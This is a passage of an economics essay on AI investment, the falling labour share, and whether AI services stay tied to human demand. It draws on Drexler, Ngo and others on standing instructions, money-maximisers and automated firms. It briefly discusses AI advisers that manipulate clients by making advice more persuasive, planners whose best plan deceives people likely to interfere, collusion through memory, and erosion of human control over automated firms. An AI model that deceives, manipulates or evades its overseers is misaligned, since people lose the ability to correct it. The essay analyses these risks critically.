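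His projection that the five companies will make more than $800 billion in capital expenditures in 2026 gives a rough idea of the size of AI investment. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts US GDP at about $33 trillion, so this spending would equal about 2.4 per cent of GDP. The comparison is loose because the companies also build abroad and buy things unrelated to AI, while other firms invest in AI too. Americans still spend about 28 times as much on consumption. At the growth rates in the example above, investment of this size would take about 20 years to overtake consumption.

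Recent growth is lopsided in the same way as the example. In the third quarter of 2026, consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent while investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 per cent, according to the first official estimate (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). The Bureau of Economic Analysis later raised its estimate of overall growth from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to the AI buildout, software investment and consumer spending.

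The longer record looks less dramatic than that one quarter, which is a poor guide to the next fifteen years. According to McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)*, US investment in data centres tripled in the three years after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, but total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP. Many other kinds of investment fell relative to GDP. Over those three years, AI spending mostly displaced other investment and took little from consumption.

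### What could replace wages

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to explain where people's purchasing power comes from. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all work mainly for their own benefit, and together they supply a customer with a cup of coffee. The customer can pay because she does useful work too. People therefore influence the economy both as workers and as buyers, and most of them can buy because they work. The services argument still has people as buyers but does not account for where their money comes from.

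The labour share has already fallen well below 60 per cent. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8 per cent, the lowest level in an official series that began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It was 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). International Business Times uses another measure, reporting that wages and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and that the year is on course to be the first below 50 per cent since records began in 1929. These measures use different definitions, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The falling share doesn't mean that pay has fallen, only that profits have grown faster.

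More surprisingly, consumption rose from 66.0 to 67.6 per cent of GDP between 2000 and 2026, while the official labour share fell by 11 percentage points. Households as a group have kept buying even though workers receive a smaller share of the economy's income.

Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes the latest growth in consumption largely to stock market gains. Marketplace's *The economy grew 3.4% this summer* (2026) reports that AI-driven share prices provide much of the wealth cushioning higher-income spenders, and that consumers also saved less. Owning part of the AI boom can therefore support spending, but only by people who own shares, and that support could disappear quickly if investors changed their minds about AI. Consumers also can't keep saving less indefinitely.

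The general problem is easy to write down. If people spend everything they receive and don't borrow,

consumption = wages + income from ownership + transfers

Transfers here are state payments, such as pensions or a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. In an economy that produces 100 units, people might earn 60 in wages, get 10 from ownership and transfers, and consume all 70. If automation then doubles production to 200 but cuts wages to 20, people need 50 units from ownership and transfers, a quarter of production, to keep consuming 70. To keep consuming 70 per cent of production, they need 120 units, or 60 per cent of production. Meeting the first target keeps people from becoming poorer on average, but only the second maintains the share of production they consume.

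Kulveit and colleagues accept that capital ownership, redistribution or a basic income could let people share in growth even as labour's share of income approaches zero. This is a serious reply to the fear that automation must leave production without human customers. If people own the machines, or a state taxes the profits for its citizens, the money can return to people just as wages do. Whether it does depends partly on how much of their profit firms pay out rather than reinvest.

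People who own shares don't need a new political decision each year to receive income from them, but many people own few shares or none. Transfers can reach everyone, but a government has to keep paying them, and Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that it might not. He writes that the rich and powerful have always depended on other people's work, which gave workers leverage. In his account, advanced economies built welfare states after the industrial revolution to head off the threat of socialist revolution. If AI and robots replaced workers, elites would lose their incentive to support a basic income and might try to undo older reforms such as public education. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that a state would have less reason to represent its citizens if its taxes came mainly from AI profits.

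Carvalho presents this as an extreme possibility, and it requires elites to act together against a majority that can still vote. Pensioners already receive transfers without working, because they vote and because younger people expect to be old one day. Still, his argument exposes a weakness in the appeal to transfers. A rich economy could afford to pay people, but that doesn't explain why those in control would keep doing so. If leverage matters as much as he thinks, people would do better to secure ownership or legal rights to income while employers still need them.

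He also expects that GDP could shrink dramatically if machines replaced people. This fits an economy of bounded services in which only people make first requests, because people who lost their wages would order less. But the lost wages become somebody's profit. If the owners spend it, production serves a smaller group of people. If firms keep it and order more machines, the chain of requests no longer begins with a household, and the loss of purchasing power has led production to decouple from human demand.

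### When data centres and households want the same chips

People could keep their incomes and still be able to buy less if AI firms outbid them for something both need. Computer chips were an example in 2026, because phones, personal computers and the machines in data centres all need them. Baker reports that demand for chips and related technology pushed their prices up sharply. Prices for computers and related equipment, which had been falling, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter.

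Such price increases are hardest on people with little to spend. A data centre operator can pay more for a chip if it expects to earn the money back, but a household with a fixed sum for a laptop has to wait or settle for a worse one.

The competition extends beyond chips. Rainey reports that housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3 per cent as data centres displaced home building. Baker mentions widespread reports of businesses unable to find construction workers, though he also blames deportations. Electricity may be next, since Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that one 200-megawatt data centre campus uses as much a year as about 170,000 average American households.

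High prices give manufacturers a reason to build more chip factories, so competition for chips may ease, but the supply of land can't grow in this way. Competition for chips is therefore a mild version of the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which AI systems outbid people for resources whose supply can't easily grow.

This competition isn't decoupling in itself. Some data-centre chips run services that people use every day, and those users compete with computer buyers just as households compete with one another. Other chips support investment whose eventual customers nobody can yet identify. But even if all the work in data centres could be traced to paying humans, and every AI system there finished its tasks on time, a household with little money might still go without a new computer. This is because the chain of requests carries the wants of people who can pay, and gives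 the most weight to those who can pay the most.

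## When firms and institutions make the requests

Many of the buyers with the most to spend on AI services are firms, ministries and pension funds. They request and pay for work, but they don't want anything in the way a household wants a table. Production serves people only if these requests also come from something a person wants.

### How a firm's request differs from a household's

People who order a kitchen table use it themselves, so they notice if it wobbles and can send it back. The manufacturer's order for oak, which is derived demand, has to pass other tests. A purchasing manager accepts the delivery if it meets the specification at the agreed price. Her director looks at the margin on tables, the board at the return on the whole business, and the owners at dividends and the share price. In a public agency, a budget takes the place of profit, and managers ask whether the work fits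 the agency's remit and this year's funding.

Large organisations need tests such as return on investment because a director can't ask every customer about every decision. But these tests also allow one product to replace another without anyone at the firm noticing a loss. If tables return 8 per cent on the money invested and warehouse racking returns 12, then by that test the board should switch to racking, even though a household that needs somewhere to eat can't use racking instead.

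A firm is connected to people through the products it sells and the profit it earns. If a firm sells shelving only to automated warehouses, and those warehouses no longer store anything for households, its products no longer serve people. Its profit still can, if part of it goes to human owners instead of back into the business. The owners can then spend that money on what they want, as long as other firms still make it.

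### A listed company and its shareholders

Suppose a teacher's pension fund owns shares in the furniture manufacturer. The fund's managers vote for the board, the board appoints a chief executive, the chief executive approves a plan, and a department head asks a purchasing service for oak. The request leads back to the teacher, but she has never expressed a view about oak or even about tables. She wants an income when she retires, and the manufacturer could provide it just as well by making racking instead of tables.

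If the company reinvests all its profit for thirty years, the fund can still sell the shares to pay her pension. But the money comes from another investor, and the company pays out nothing. That investor buys the shares because he expects the company to pay out later, or expects to resell them to someone who believes it will. If the company never pays out, its growth gives its owners as a group nothing to spend.

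Requests also lose information as they pass down the chain. The teacher would like a comfortable old age in a town with clean air. Her fund asks the company for a good return, and the board asks the chief executive for higher profit. Human managers take account of some of what these instructions leave out, if only because they live in the same towns. A system told only to raise profit would have no such reason to do so. Whether automated firms would serve shareholders even in the narrow sense of raising profit is disputed, and depends largely on how the firms compete.

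### A state and its military

When a ministry orders school desks, the chain of demand runs through a budget and a legislature to voters and taxpayers. Unlike a market chain, it gives weight to people with no money. But citizens can only vote on a government's whole record every few years, and can't send back a single bad delivery.

Military orders raise a different difficulty, because how much one state buys depends on what its rival buys. Suppose each of two states wants 10 units of forces for its own reasons, plus 0.8 units for every unit the other state has. If *x* is the size of each force, then

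*x* = 10 + 0.8*x*, so *x* = 50

Each state has 40 of its 50 units only because the other state has 50. Every order traces back to citizens who want to be safe, and national accounts would record all the spending as final demand. Yet both populations might be just as safe with 10 units each, and they would have much more to spend on other things. If each state wanted to match its rival's forces one for one and add 10, the build-up would never stop. The two states would then resemble Alexander's steelmaker and robot maker, except that their orders would trace back to real citizens.

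Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states could not easily leave such a race. They say a force without AI would be outmatched, so governments would have to rely on automated defence, and control would pass to AI through many small decisions that each looked sensible. They reason from competitive pressure and give no example of a military that has lost control in this way. The pressure to buy automated defences is more plausible than the loss of control, because a government can depend on a weapon and still decide when to use it.

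### Companies that own one another

An index fund that owns a thousand companies lengthens the chain of ownership, but the chain still ends with people because savers own the fund. It may not end with people when companies or funds own each other in a ring. Alexander expected the ultimate shareholders to be human, but that could be true even if people held only a small stake in such a ring.

Suppose two companies each earn 100 a year from their business. Each owns a fraction *c* of the other, and people own the rest. Each company distributes a fraction *d* of its income as dividends and reinvests what remains. Its total income *I* includes dividends from the other company:

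*I* = 100 + *cdI*, so *I* = 100 / (1 − *cd*)

People receive (1 − *c*)*dI* from each company, which comes to

payout = 100 × *d*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *cd*)

| Share each company owns of the other | Payout if companies distribute everything | Payout if they distribute 90% | Payout if they distribute half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| 50% | 100 | 82 | 33 |
| 90% | 100 | 47 | 9 |
| 99% | 100 | 8 | 1 |

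If the companies distribute all their income, cross-ownership makes no difference, because the money passes between them until all of it has reached people. If they keep part of their income, they keep part of the remaining money each time it passes between them. With 90 per cent cross-ownership, companies that distribute half their income pass only 9 per cent of their business profit to people, though either company's dividend policy would look ordinary to an outsider.

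People would lose control before they lost the income. Holders of 10 per cent of the shares can't outvote the other 90 per cent, so the managers of each company could keep the managers of the other in office, and together they could decide how much to distribute. AI systems could do the same if they were the managers. If the companies used their retained profit to buy out the remaining human shareholders, people would receive one last payment, and after that no request could be traced back to a human owner of the ring.

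### Who asks for AI work now

Developers' own studies show that individuals make heavy personal use of chatbots. Gizmodo reports from OpenAI's research that the work-related share of ChatGPT use fell from about 47 per cent in June 2024 to 27 per cent in June 2025. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes a steady decline up to December 2025, and OpenAI (2026) found that the balance between work and personal use followed past trends in early 2026. But these figures cover only accounts that individuals generally manage. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that the data therefore probably underrepresent business use.

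Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations on Claude.ai, its service for individual users, in November 2025. Claude classified 46 per cent of them as work, 35 per cent as personal and 19 per cent as coursework. Anthropic's next report (2026) found that by February 2026 the personal share had risen to 42 per cent and coursework had fallen to 12 per cent, leaving the work share about the same. Firms use the application programming interface (API) to build Claude into their own software. Work made up 74 per cent of API requests in November, and in about three-quarters of all API requests the customer handed over the task with little further involvement, compared with fewer than half of conversations on Claude.ai.

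Household demand is sometimes easy to tell apart from demand by firms and institutions. Anthropic's June report (2026) found that recipe requests, about the clearest example of household demand for AI, are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. Work accounts for 80 per cent of conversations that produce marketing content. But translation is 42 per cent for work and 44 per cent personal, so the type of service doesn't always show whose demand it serves. The kind of request also differs, since people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Outside work, they mostly seek information and then decide for themselves what to do with it.

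Message counts are becoming a poorer guide to who is asking for what. In the June data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article involved 13 exchanges, while the median session that produced one with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a single human prompt. The API records that Anthropic analysed also do not link a request to the exchanges before it. An auditor could not use these records to trace a chain of requests back to a household, or even to count the requests that came from other AI systems.

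The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 per cent of US businesses were using AI between December 2025 and May 2026. By early October the share was 24.6 per cent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the same survey. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates recent averages of 40.7 per cent for firms with 250 or more employees but only 21 to 24 per cent for firms with fewer than 50. He also explains that comparisons with 2025 are misleading because until November of that year the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, whereas it now asks about any business function.

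Other measures give much higher figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. The figures differ partly because the measures weight firms differently. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of US firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

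The working paper also found that, among firms using AI, 52 per cent used it in sales and marketing and 45 per cent in strategy and business development, compared with 41 per cent in information technology. Two-thirds used it only to help with tasks, not to take them over. So AI had already entered the part of the firm that decides what to make, but people there were mostly still making the requests.

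### Developers as their own customers

AI developers are also large users of AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

When a developer uses Claude to help build the next Claude, it comes closer than most businesses to an industry that supplies itself, because the new model can then do more of the building. The developer still depends on outsiders for money. Suppose it sells 60 of its 100 units of computing power and uses 40 for research. If its customers left, it would lose the income that pays for all 100 and could continue only as long as investors covered the loss. But customers don't decide how the developer divides the 100 units. It might raise its research from 40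 to 60 because a rival had done so, much as two rival states match each other's forces.

Drexler answers the worry that people drop out of such research by separating participating in research from guiding and monitoring it. People who participate can slow the work down, but people who guide it set objectives and assess results from outside, so they need not delay it. The 26 per cent estimate measures only who led the work, so on this view Claude could lead far more of it while people still chose its aims.

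Research still needs guidance, and one of Drexler's examples is to evaluate new components by how well they perform when developers build applications with them. This would tie research to what users ask for. A developer that judged its research only by scores on its own tests could improve its models for a long time without learning whether anyone wanted the improvements.

### The redundant chief executive

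Researchers who hand over experiments usually still have someone above them. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) considers what happens when the person at the top of a firm has nothing left to add. He had discussed the services model with Drexler several times and read most of Drexler's report, but he doubted many of its conclusions, including that complex tasks divide neatly between services.

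In his argument about executives, Ngo grants that the first superintelligent AI is a system of services. One service advises the chief executive on strategy and another carries out her decisions. At first she catches mistakes in both, but she catches fewer as the services improve, until her involvement no longer improves the advice or the work. Firms under pressure to be efficient then have no reason to keep her. The services merge into one system that decides and acts, and its owners may well give it an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats from AI.

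The agreement matters because every service could do what its client asked until the client gave the whole system an open-ended goal. The furniture firm could then move into racking without anyone making another request.

The weakest step is the assumption that a chief executive is there only to improve on advice. She also takes responsibility when things go wrong, and she can decide that the firm will accept a lower profit to go on making tables. A better profit forecast doesn't replace that decision. The argument also proves too much, because it would make any board or fund manager who can't improve on the advice redundant too. Removing them all would leave the teacher instructing the system directly, which would bring the firm closer to a human want than it is now. The danger comes from reducing everything the teacher wants to one number and then removing everyone who might have noticed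 the difference between the two.

AI was far from replacing executives when Yotzov and colleagues surveyed them. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but on average for only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. These answers date from early 2026 at the latest and concern much weaker systems than Ngo had in mind, so they show very little about how much firms will eventually automate.

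### Drexler's reply

Drexler argues in Section 27 of his report that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, though he accepts that they will hand over tactical ones. A defensive missile launch or a high-frequency trade has to start before a person could react, so whoever insists on human control may lose. Strategic decisions differ because the stakes are higher, the criteria are often unclear and there is usually more time. People can also take their time deciding whether to authorise a fast response. The United States, for example, has spent decades planning and revising a nuclear strategy that provides for very fast strikes.

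Drexler mainly argues that a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a chief executive can benefit from the AI's judgement without giving up her own. If time is short, she can pick by instinct from a list of good options. He also thinks the case for ceding control gets weaker for higher-level decisions, because handing them over brings more risk and less benefit. He expects senior people to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged", perhaps by more powerful people who no longer trust them.

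The reply requires advice that doesn't manipulate the person who receives it. Let *p* be the chance that a client follows a piece of advice and *v* the value of the result if she does. An adviser trained to produce results will try to maximise *p* × *v*, so it can raise its score by making its advice more persuasive, for example by playing down a risk. Suppose plan A is worth 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance, while plan B is worth 7 and has a 90 per cent chance. This adviser will recommend B, which scores 6.3 against 5 for A. Drexler proposes training advisers on *v* alone. Such an adviser would recommend A and couldn't raise its score through persuasion, but Drexler expects that competition will often favour the persuasive kind.

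Drexler and Ngo could both be right about the chief executive. If all the options are excellent, her choice adds little to profit, as Ngo argues. But choosing takes her an afternoon, so keeping her costs little, as Drexler argues. Her salary would be a tiny share of a large company's spending. The important questions are then whether the delay she causes is expensive and whether she really makes the choice.

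### When rivals decide faster

Suppose a chief executive takes two days to approve an investment, while a rival's system approves one immediately. The loss from the delay depends on how quickly the opportunity loses value. If its value halves every *h* days, a delay of *t* days loses a fraction 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*) of it. A two-day delay therefore loses 0.4 per cent of the value if the half-life is a year, about 4.5 per cent if it is a month, which might matter in a business with thin margins, and 75 per cent if it is a day.

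Building a factory for racking is probably a choice with a longer half-life, and Drexler's reply works well for such choices. But half-lives can shorten. If suppliers, customers and rivals all decide in minutes, the best site and the best contract may be gone within hours, and a choice that used to be strategic becomes tactical by his own test. Hendrycks and colleagues expect something like this. They argue that firms which refuse to let AI guide their decisions will fall behind, and that replacing human managers will come to seem inevitable because commerce moves faster than people can follow. However, they don't distinguish between tactics and strategy, and their first claim is consistent with an executive who takes AI advice but still makes the decisions.

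Drexler suggests that people could approve strategies in advance, with a lot of room for extraordinary events. The furniture firm's board might authorise its system to build one racking factory if demand passes a certain level. The board still makes the decision as long as the conditions are specific. If it instead authorises any investment that earns more than 10 per cent, it has let the system choose what the firm makes.

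A firm can also change direction without any strategic decision. One service fills spare hours on the saws with the best-paying orders, another offers discounts to customers who never return goods, and a third buys the material that sells fastest. Each choice is small, quick and tactical, so Drexler's argument gives no reason for a human to make it. After three years of such choices, the firm may make mostly racking instead of tables. The chief executive still has the authority to reverse this, but by then the table customers have gone elsewhere, and returning to tables would be expensive, although continuing to make them would have cost almost nothing.

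### When approval becomes a formality

Now suppose that speed doesn't matter, and the chief executive receives three plans every Monday with one marked as the best. For the first few months she reads them all and sometimes picks a different one, but her picks do slightly worse. After two years she approves the marked plan within minutes. She has kept her authority, as Drexler predicted, but the firm would do the same things without her.

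Her record of approvals doesn't prove this by itself, since she should accept good advice. The firm could test her better by occasionally including a bad plan and seeing whether she notices. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI lose the skills they would need to take back control, which suggests that she would do worse on the test each year. The same objection applies to the instinctive choice that Drexler allows under time pressure. If she chooses without understanding the options, the result depends mostly on whoever listed them.

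It would help to apply Drexler's own standard for a good list, under which advisers offer options with different trade-offs and leave one out only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in one. Suppose making only racking earns 12 and supplies no tables, making both earns 10 and supplies 50 tables, and making only tables earns 8 and supplies 100. If the list reports both profit and tables, all three options stay on it and the chief executive can choose among them. If it reports only profit, the first option beats the others and is the only one left.

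Someone has to tell the adviser that tables matter. The chief executive could do it, but she answers to a board that judges her by profit, and the board answers to funds that judge it by returns. Unless the owners ask for something besides a return, she will have trouble explaining why she chose the plan that earned 10.

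## How a standing instruction turns a service into an agent

Owners who ask for tables as well as profit still have to decide how long their request lasts. A household asks for one table, and the work stops when the table arrives. A furniture firm is more likely to want oak always in stock, and a manager would rather give that order once than every week. Such an order is a standing instruction, a request that keeps generating new tasks until someone withdraws it.

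Standing instructions make the first of the five conditions, that each task ends, harder to meet. The philosopher Boudry writes in *What Does AI Want?* that if nobody asks today's AI systems anything, "they'll just sit there impassively until the end of time". This is true of a model on its own, but a few lines of ordinary code can prompt it on a schedule for ten years without a person doing so.

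### From one call to an open-ended loop

Suppose the firm asks a purchasing service for three quotes on 200 oak boards. The service is bounded so far, because it finishes once it has returned the quotes.

The firm then wants to buy the boards at a good price. A programmer puts the service in a loop that asks for offers every morning and stops when one comes in under $30 a board, but sets no deadline. If such an offer has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each day, the average wait is 20 days, and the chance that the loop is still running after 60 days is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. If oak has become permanently more expensive, the offer never comes and the loop never stops. Because the programmer forgot to limit the number of tries, the system can keep trying indefinitely without anyone having given it an ambition.

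A buyer that forgets everything overnight will ask the same mill the same question each morning, so the programmer adds a file of notes. The system can now record that one mill delivers late and another promised a discount in March. Memory adds no goal, but it lets each run continue where the last one stopped, so a task can span many runs. It also weakens a safeguard against collusion. Drexler argues that AI systems giving advice would struggle to collude if developers used fixed copies with no memory of earlier problems, because each decision would then stand alone. When a buyer has years of notes on its suppliers, and they keep notes on the buyer, each decision is part of a long series.

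The next step is to add a trigger, so that the system checks the store every night and buys oak whenever fewer than 50 boards remain. Each purchase still ends, but nobody requests it, and the purchases would continue even if the manager who set the rule retired.

The system also needs money, so the firm gives it a company card with a limit of $5,000 a month. That allows $600,000 of spending over ten years, and the total has no ceiling if the instruction has no end. The source of the money matters even more than the limit. While the firm pays the card bill, someone in the accounts department can stop paying. If the system is allowed to sell surplus oak and keep the proceeds, it could cover its own costs. A starting balance of $5,000 that earned 5 per cent a month would grow to about $93,000 in five years and $1.7 million in ten.

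Finally, the manager replaces "keep 50 boards in the store" with "keep our timber costs down" and lets the system decide how, which makes the system an autonomous agent. It might look for new mills, buy ahead of a price rise or lease a forest.

The finished program is short:

```
notes = []
while not withdrawn(instruction):           # DURATION: no end date
    wait_for(clock or trigger)              # nobody has to ask
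    budget = refill(account)                # RESOURCES: no total limit
    for task in plan(instruction, notes):   # TASK: chosen by the system
        tries = 0
        repeat:
            result = service(task, budget)  # still a bounded service
            tries = tries + 1
        until check(result) or tries == 5
        notes.append(result)
```

The line of code that calls the service has not changed since the first day. An inspector who looked only at that line would find a task, a budget and a time limit. The firm lost each of these limits in the surrounding code, most of which contains no AI.

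Drexler argues that the jobs surrounding a service, such as consulting users, supplying resources and monitoring quality, are also bounded in scope and duration. He is right about each individual job, such as one night's stock check. But his argument doesn't cover the series of nightly checks, which continues until someone remembers to stop it.

For an economy, the important change comes when a system can extend its own list of tasks and pay for them without anyone asking. Asking at which step the oak buyer became an agent doesn't help much. In his 2018 talk, Drexler said he was inclined to use the word for any system that is best thought of as directed towards goals and that also plans and interacts with the world. Self-driving cars fit that description, and so would the oak buyer from quite early on, when it was still harmless.

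### A plan maker and a plan executor

The `plan` step in the program could be a bounded service, and readers of Drexler's report have disagreed about this possibility. Two services can split any long task between them. A plan maker runs for an hour and returns a plan. A plan executor takes a plan in progress, carries out the next step and stops. Each service is bounded, but together they can pursue a task that lasts for years.

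Some defenders of the services model think the pair stays harmless. The plan maker has no goals beyond its hour, and the executor considers only the next step, so neither has a reason to protect itself or gather resources. Nobody has trained the two as a unit to bring about a distant result. People can also read the plan before the executor acts on it, or have another model predict whether they would approve of it. An opaque agent with the same goal would give them no plan to read and might resist attempts to change that goal.

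Critics reply that the long-term goal is now in the plan and in the loop that carries it out. If someone asks for a plan to cure cancer and sets no other limits, the plan that scores best might include deceiving anyone likely to interfere, even though the planner stops working once the plan is written. A human reader would reject such a plan, but someone in a hurry could skip the human review and train the planner to write for the executor instead. Defenders grant that a drive to gather resources can reappear in the plan, but they expect people to find and fix it more easily there. They can also object that curing cancer is far too broad a task for one service, and that people should first break it into narrower ones.

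A planner and an executor act more like an agent when the executor reports back often enough for the planner to revise the plan. Suppose a plan to open a second workshop has 20 steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of working. If the pair plans only once, it succeeds about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). If the planner can suggest one alternative for each step that fails, with the same odds, the success rate rises to about 82 per cent (0.99²⁰). Because the pair that replans responds to a failed step by trying another way, from the outside it behaves much like a system pursuing the goal of opening the workshop. A firm would choose this pair because it is more likely to get the workshop open.

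The defenders have the stronger argument on one point, that a readable plan gives people a real chance to catch an AI system that might turn against them. A readable plan does less to prevent decoupling, because a loop can keep ordering steel whether or not anything inside it wants steel, and every step of the plan may look like a sensible business decision.

The plan can also make the instruction harder to withdraw. A planner asked to keep timber costs down for ten years might well recommend long contracts with the mills, because the mills charge less for them. Once the system has signed, stopping the loop means paying penalties. A manager who wants to switch the system off then faces the same difficulty as if it had been trying to survive, even though no part of it was.

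The loop would pause at each round if a person chose among the plans, as Drexler recommends. In travel planning, one of his examples, no system books the next trip until the traveller has picked a plan.

### Four instructions, from closed to open

Instructions differ in when they end, in what they can lead to, and in whether there is such a thing as enough.

| Instruction | When it ends | What it can lead to | What counts as enough |
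|---|---|---|---|
| Translate this page | On delivery | One translation | A good translation |
| Reorder paper when stock is low | When someone withdraws it | The same purchase, repeatedly | A full shelf |
| Cut costs every quarter | When someone withdraws it | Any change that saves money | Nothing, since each saving sets a new baseline |
| Grow this fund | When someone withdraws it | Almost anything that earns money | Nothing, and success enlarges the budget |

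A standing instruction to reorder paper has no end date, but it stops ordering when the shelf is full, much as a thermostat switches the heating off when the room is warm. An office that uses ten boxes a month gets ten, and the orders stop if the office closes. But an empty shelf triggers an order whether or not anyone wants to read what is printed. If a second standing instruction prints a weekly sales report that nobody reads, the two systems could go on buying paper and printing on it for years.

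The same thing could happen on a larger scale to Alexander's steelmaker and robot maker, which would eventually stop trading if they used only bounded services and nobody placed new orders. Suppose the steelmaker has a standing instruction to keep 100 working robots, and a fifth of them wear out each year. It orders 20 robots a year, and the robot maker buys steel to build them. If both companies can cover their costs this way, the trade continues indefinitely, even with no other customers, but it doesn't grow. If the instruction is instead to add 5 per cent more robots every quarter, the fleet grows by about 22 per cent a year and is seven times as large after ten years. A standing instruction that can be satisfied may therefore keep a pointless loop going, but the loop can take over an economy only if the instruction can't be satisfied.

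A board could tell a human manager to cut costs every quarter without alarming anyone. If an AI system saved 3 per cent each quarter, costs would be 46 per cent lower after five years. The first savings might come from turning off lights left on overnight. Later ones would have to come from using thinner wood and cheaper glue, and from serving fewer of the customers who tend to return tables. The same instruction leads to quite different work once the easy savings run out. At some point, a human manager would probably ask the board whether it still wanted the cuts.

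### Why someone would build a money-maximiser

An AI system told to grow a fund has even more freedom than one told to cut costs, because costs can't fall below zero but a fund has no upper limit. Drexler calls such systems "money-maximizers" and thinks people may well build them. In the 2018 talk, he described one that learns by trial and error, with open-ended internet access and no checks on its actions, and foresaw "some nasty scenarios". In his report, he also warns of enormous risks if autonomous corporations applied a broad understanding of the world to maximising profit without constraints.

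He defends services as a way to meet bounded goals, and growing a fund without limit isn't a bounded goal, so a money-maximiser doesn't refute his model. But the model's protection doesn't extend to this large and tempting use of AI.

The writer Gwern argued that people don't want excellent advice about which stock to buy for a few microseconds, because "we want a money pump spitting cash at us". *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) quotes this line but takes it as a reason for caution about making AI more agent-like. A trading system's goals could cover only patterns in numbers, or only the next number it outputs, while a separate process improved it. Such a system would have no reason to consider the rest of the world.

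This is convincing about the trading system. Predicting the next price is about as bounded as translating a sentence, even if a fund requests a million predictions a day. But the fund itself has an instruction to grow, and whatever reinvests the gains is running the loop. If the fund may only trade shares, it could become very rich without ordering any steel. If it may also buy mines and found companies, it could help build Alexander's economy, even if the AI at its centre only predicts prices.

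Individuals might want money-maximisers even if the economy as a whole gained nothing from them. *The Capitalist Agent* predicts AI that can run an entire business to put cash in the operator's bank account. A collection of separate services might run the same business just as well, but its owner would have to keep making requests. Drexler claims that people value AI for its services and that agents add little. That claim looks weakest in this case, because the owner wants the business to run without having to make those requests.

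As long as she spends what the fund earns, its growth serves a person. But the instruction stays in force whether or not she spends anything. If she told the system to reinvest everything and then lost interest or died, it could go on founding companies for heirs who had never withdrawn any money.

### Personal services and longer horizons

Households have their own reasons to give open-ended instructions. A service that orders dishwasher tablets needs to plan a few weeks ahead. One that manages the household budget needs to plan several years ahead, because the boiler will need replacing, and one that manages retirement savings needs to plan thirty years ahead. The better a service knows its user and the more it does without being told, the more it resembles an agent acting for her.

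Companies that sell such services have reason to encourage this, since a service that fits one customer closely is worth more to her and harder to leave. They have less reason to in broadband or rented computing, where customers gain little from personal treatment, and in other fields the law may discourage such treatment. It is an open question whether services that act for consumers would settle on some planning horizon or keep extending it.

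Drexler described a service of this kind in 2018 that would learn about a person's life and become good at reading her gestures. It would carry out plans for her within the law, after consulting another system about what other people would object to, and would offer her options before doing anything with a large impact. This division seems sensible, but it leaves small decisions to the service, and the table manufacturer drifted into racking through such decisions.

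A long planning horizon is a poor sign that a system has decoupled from human demand, though. A system that plans a teacher's retirement over thirty years is far more open-ended than one that restocks an unstaffed warehouse, yet it may stay much closer to what a person wants. It would fail her in a different way, by still carrying out the wishes she had at thirty-five when she is sixty.

### Permission to buy while the user is away

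A loop that buys things needs a way to pay, and payment companies have started to provide one. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since passed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in online.

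AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two ways to buy. A user who is present sees the final basket and approves it. A user who is going away approves a set of conditions instead, and the agent buys when it can meet them. For example, the user might ask for a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, or two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000.

Before the user leaves, the agent tells her what it thinks she wants, and she confirms it with a fingerprint or a similar check. This produces a signed record of her conditions, called an open mandate. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase, and the shop checks the purchase against her conditions. A shop that is unsure can require her to come back and confirm.

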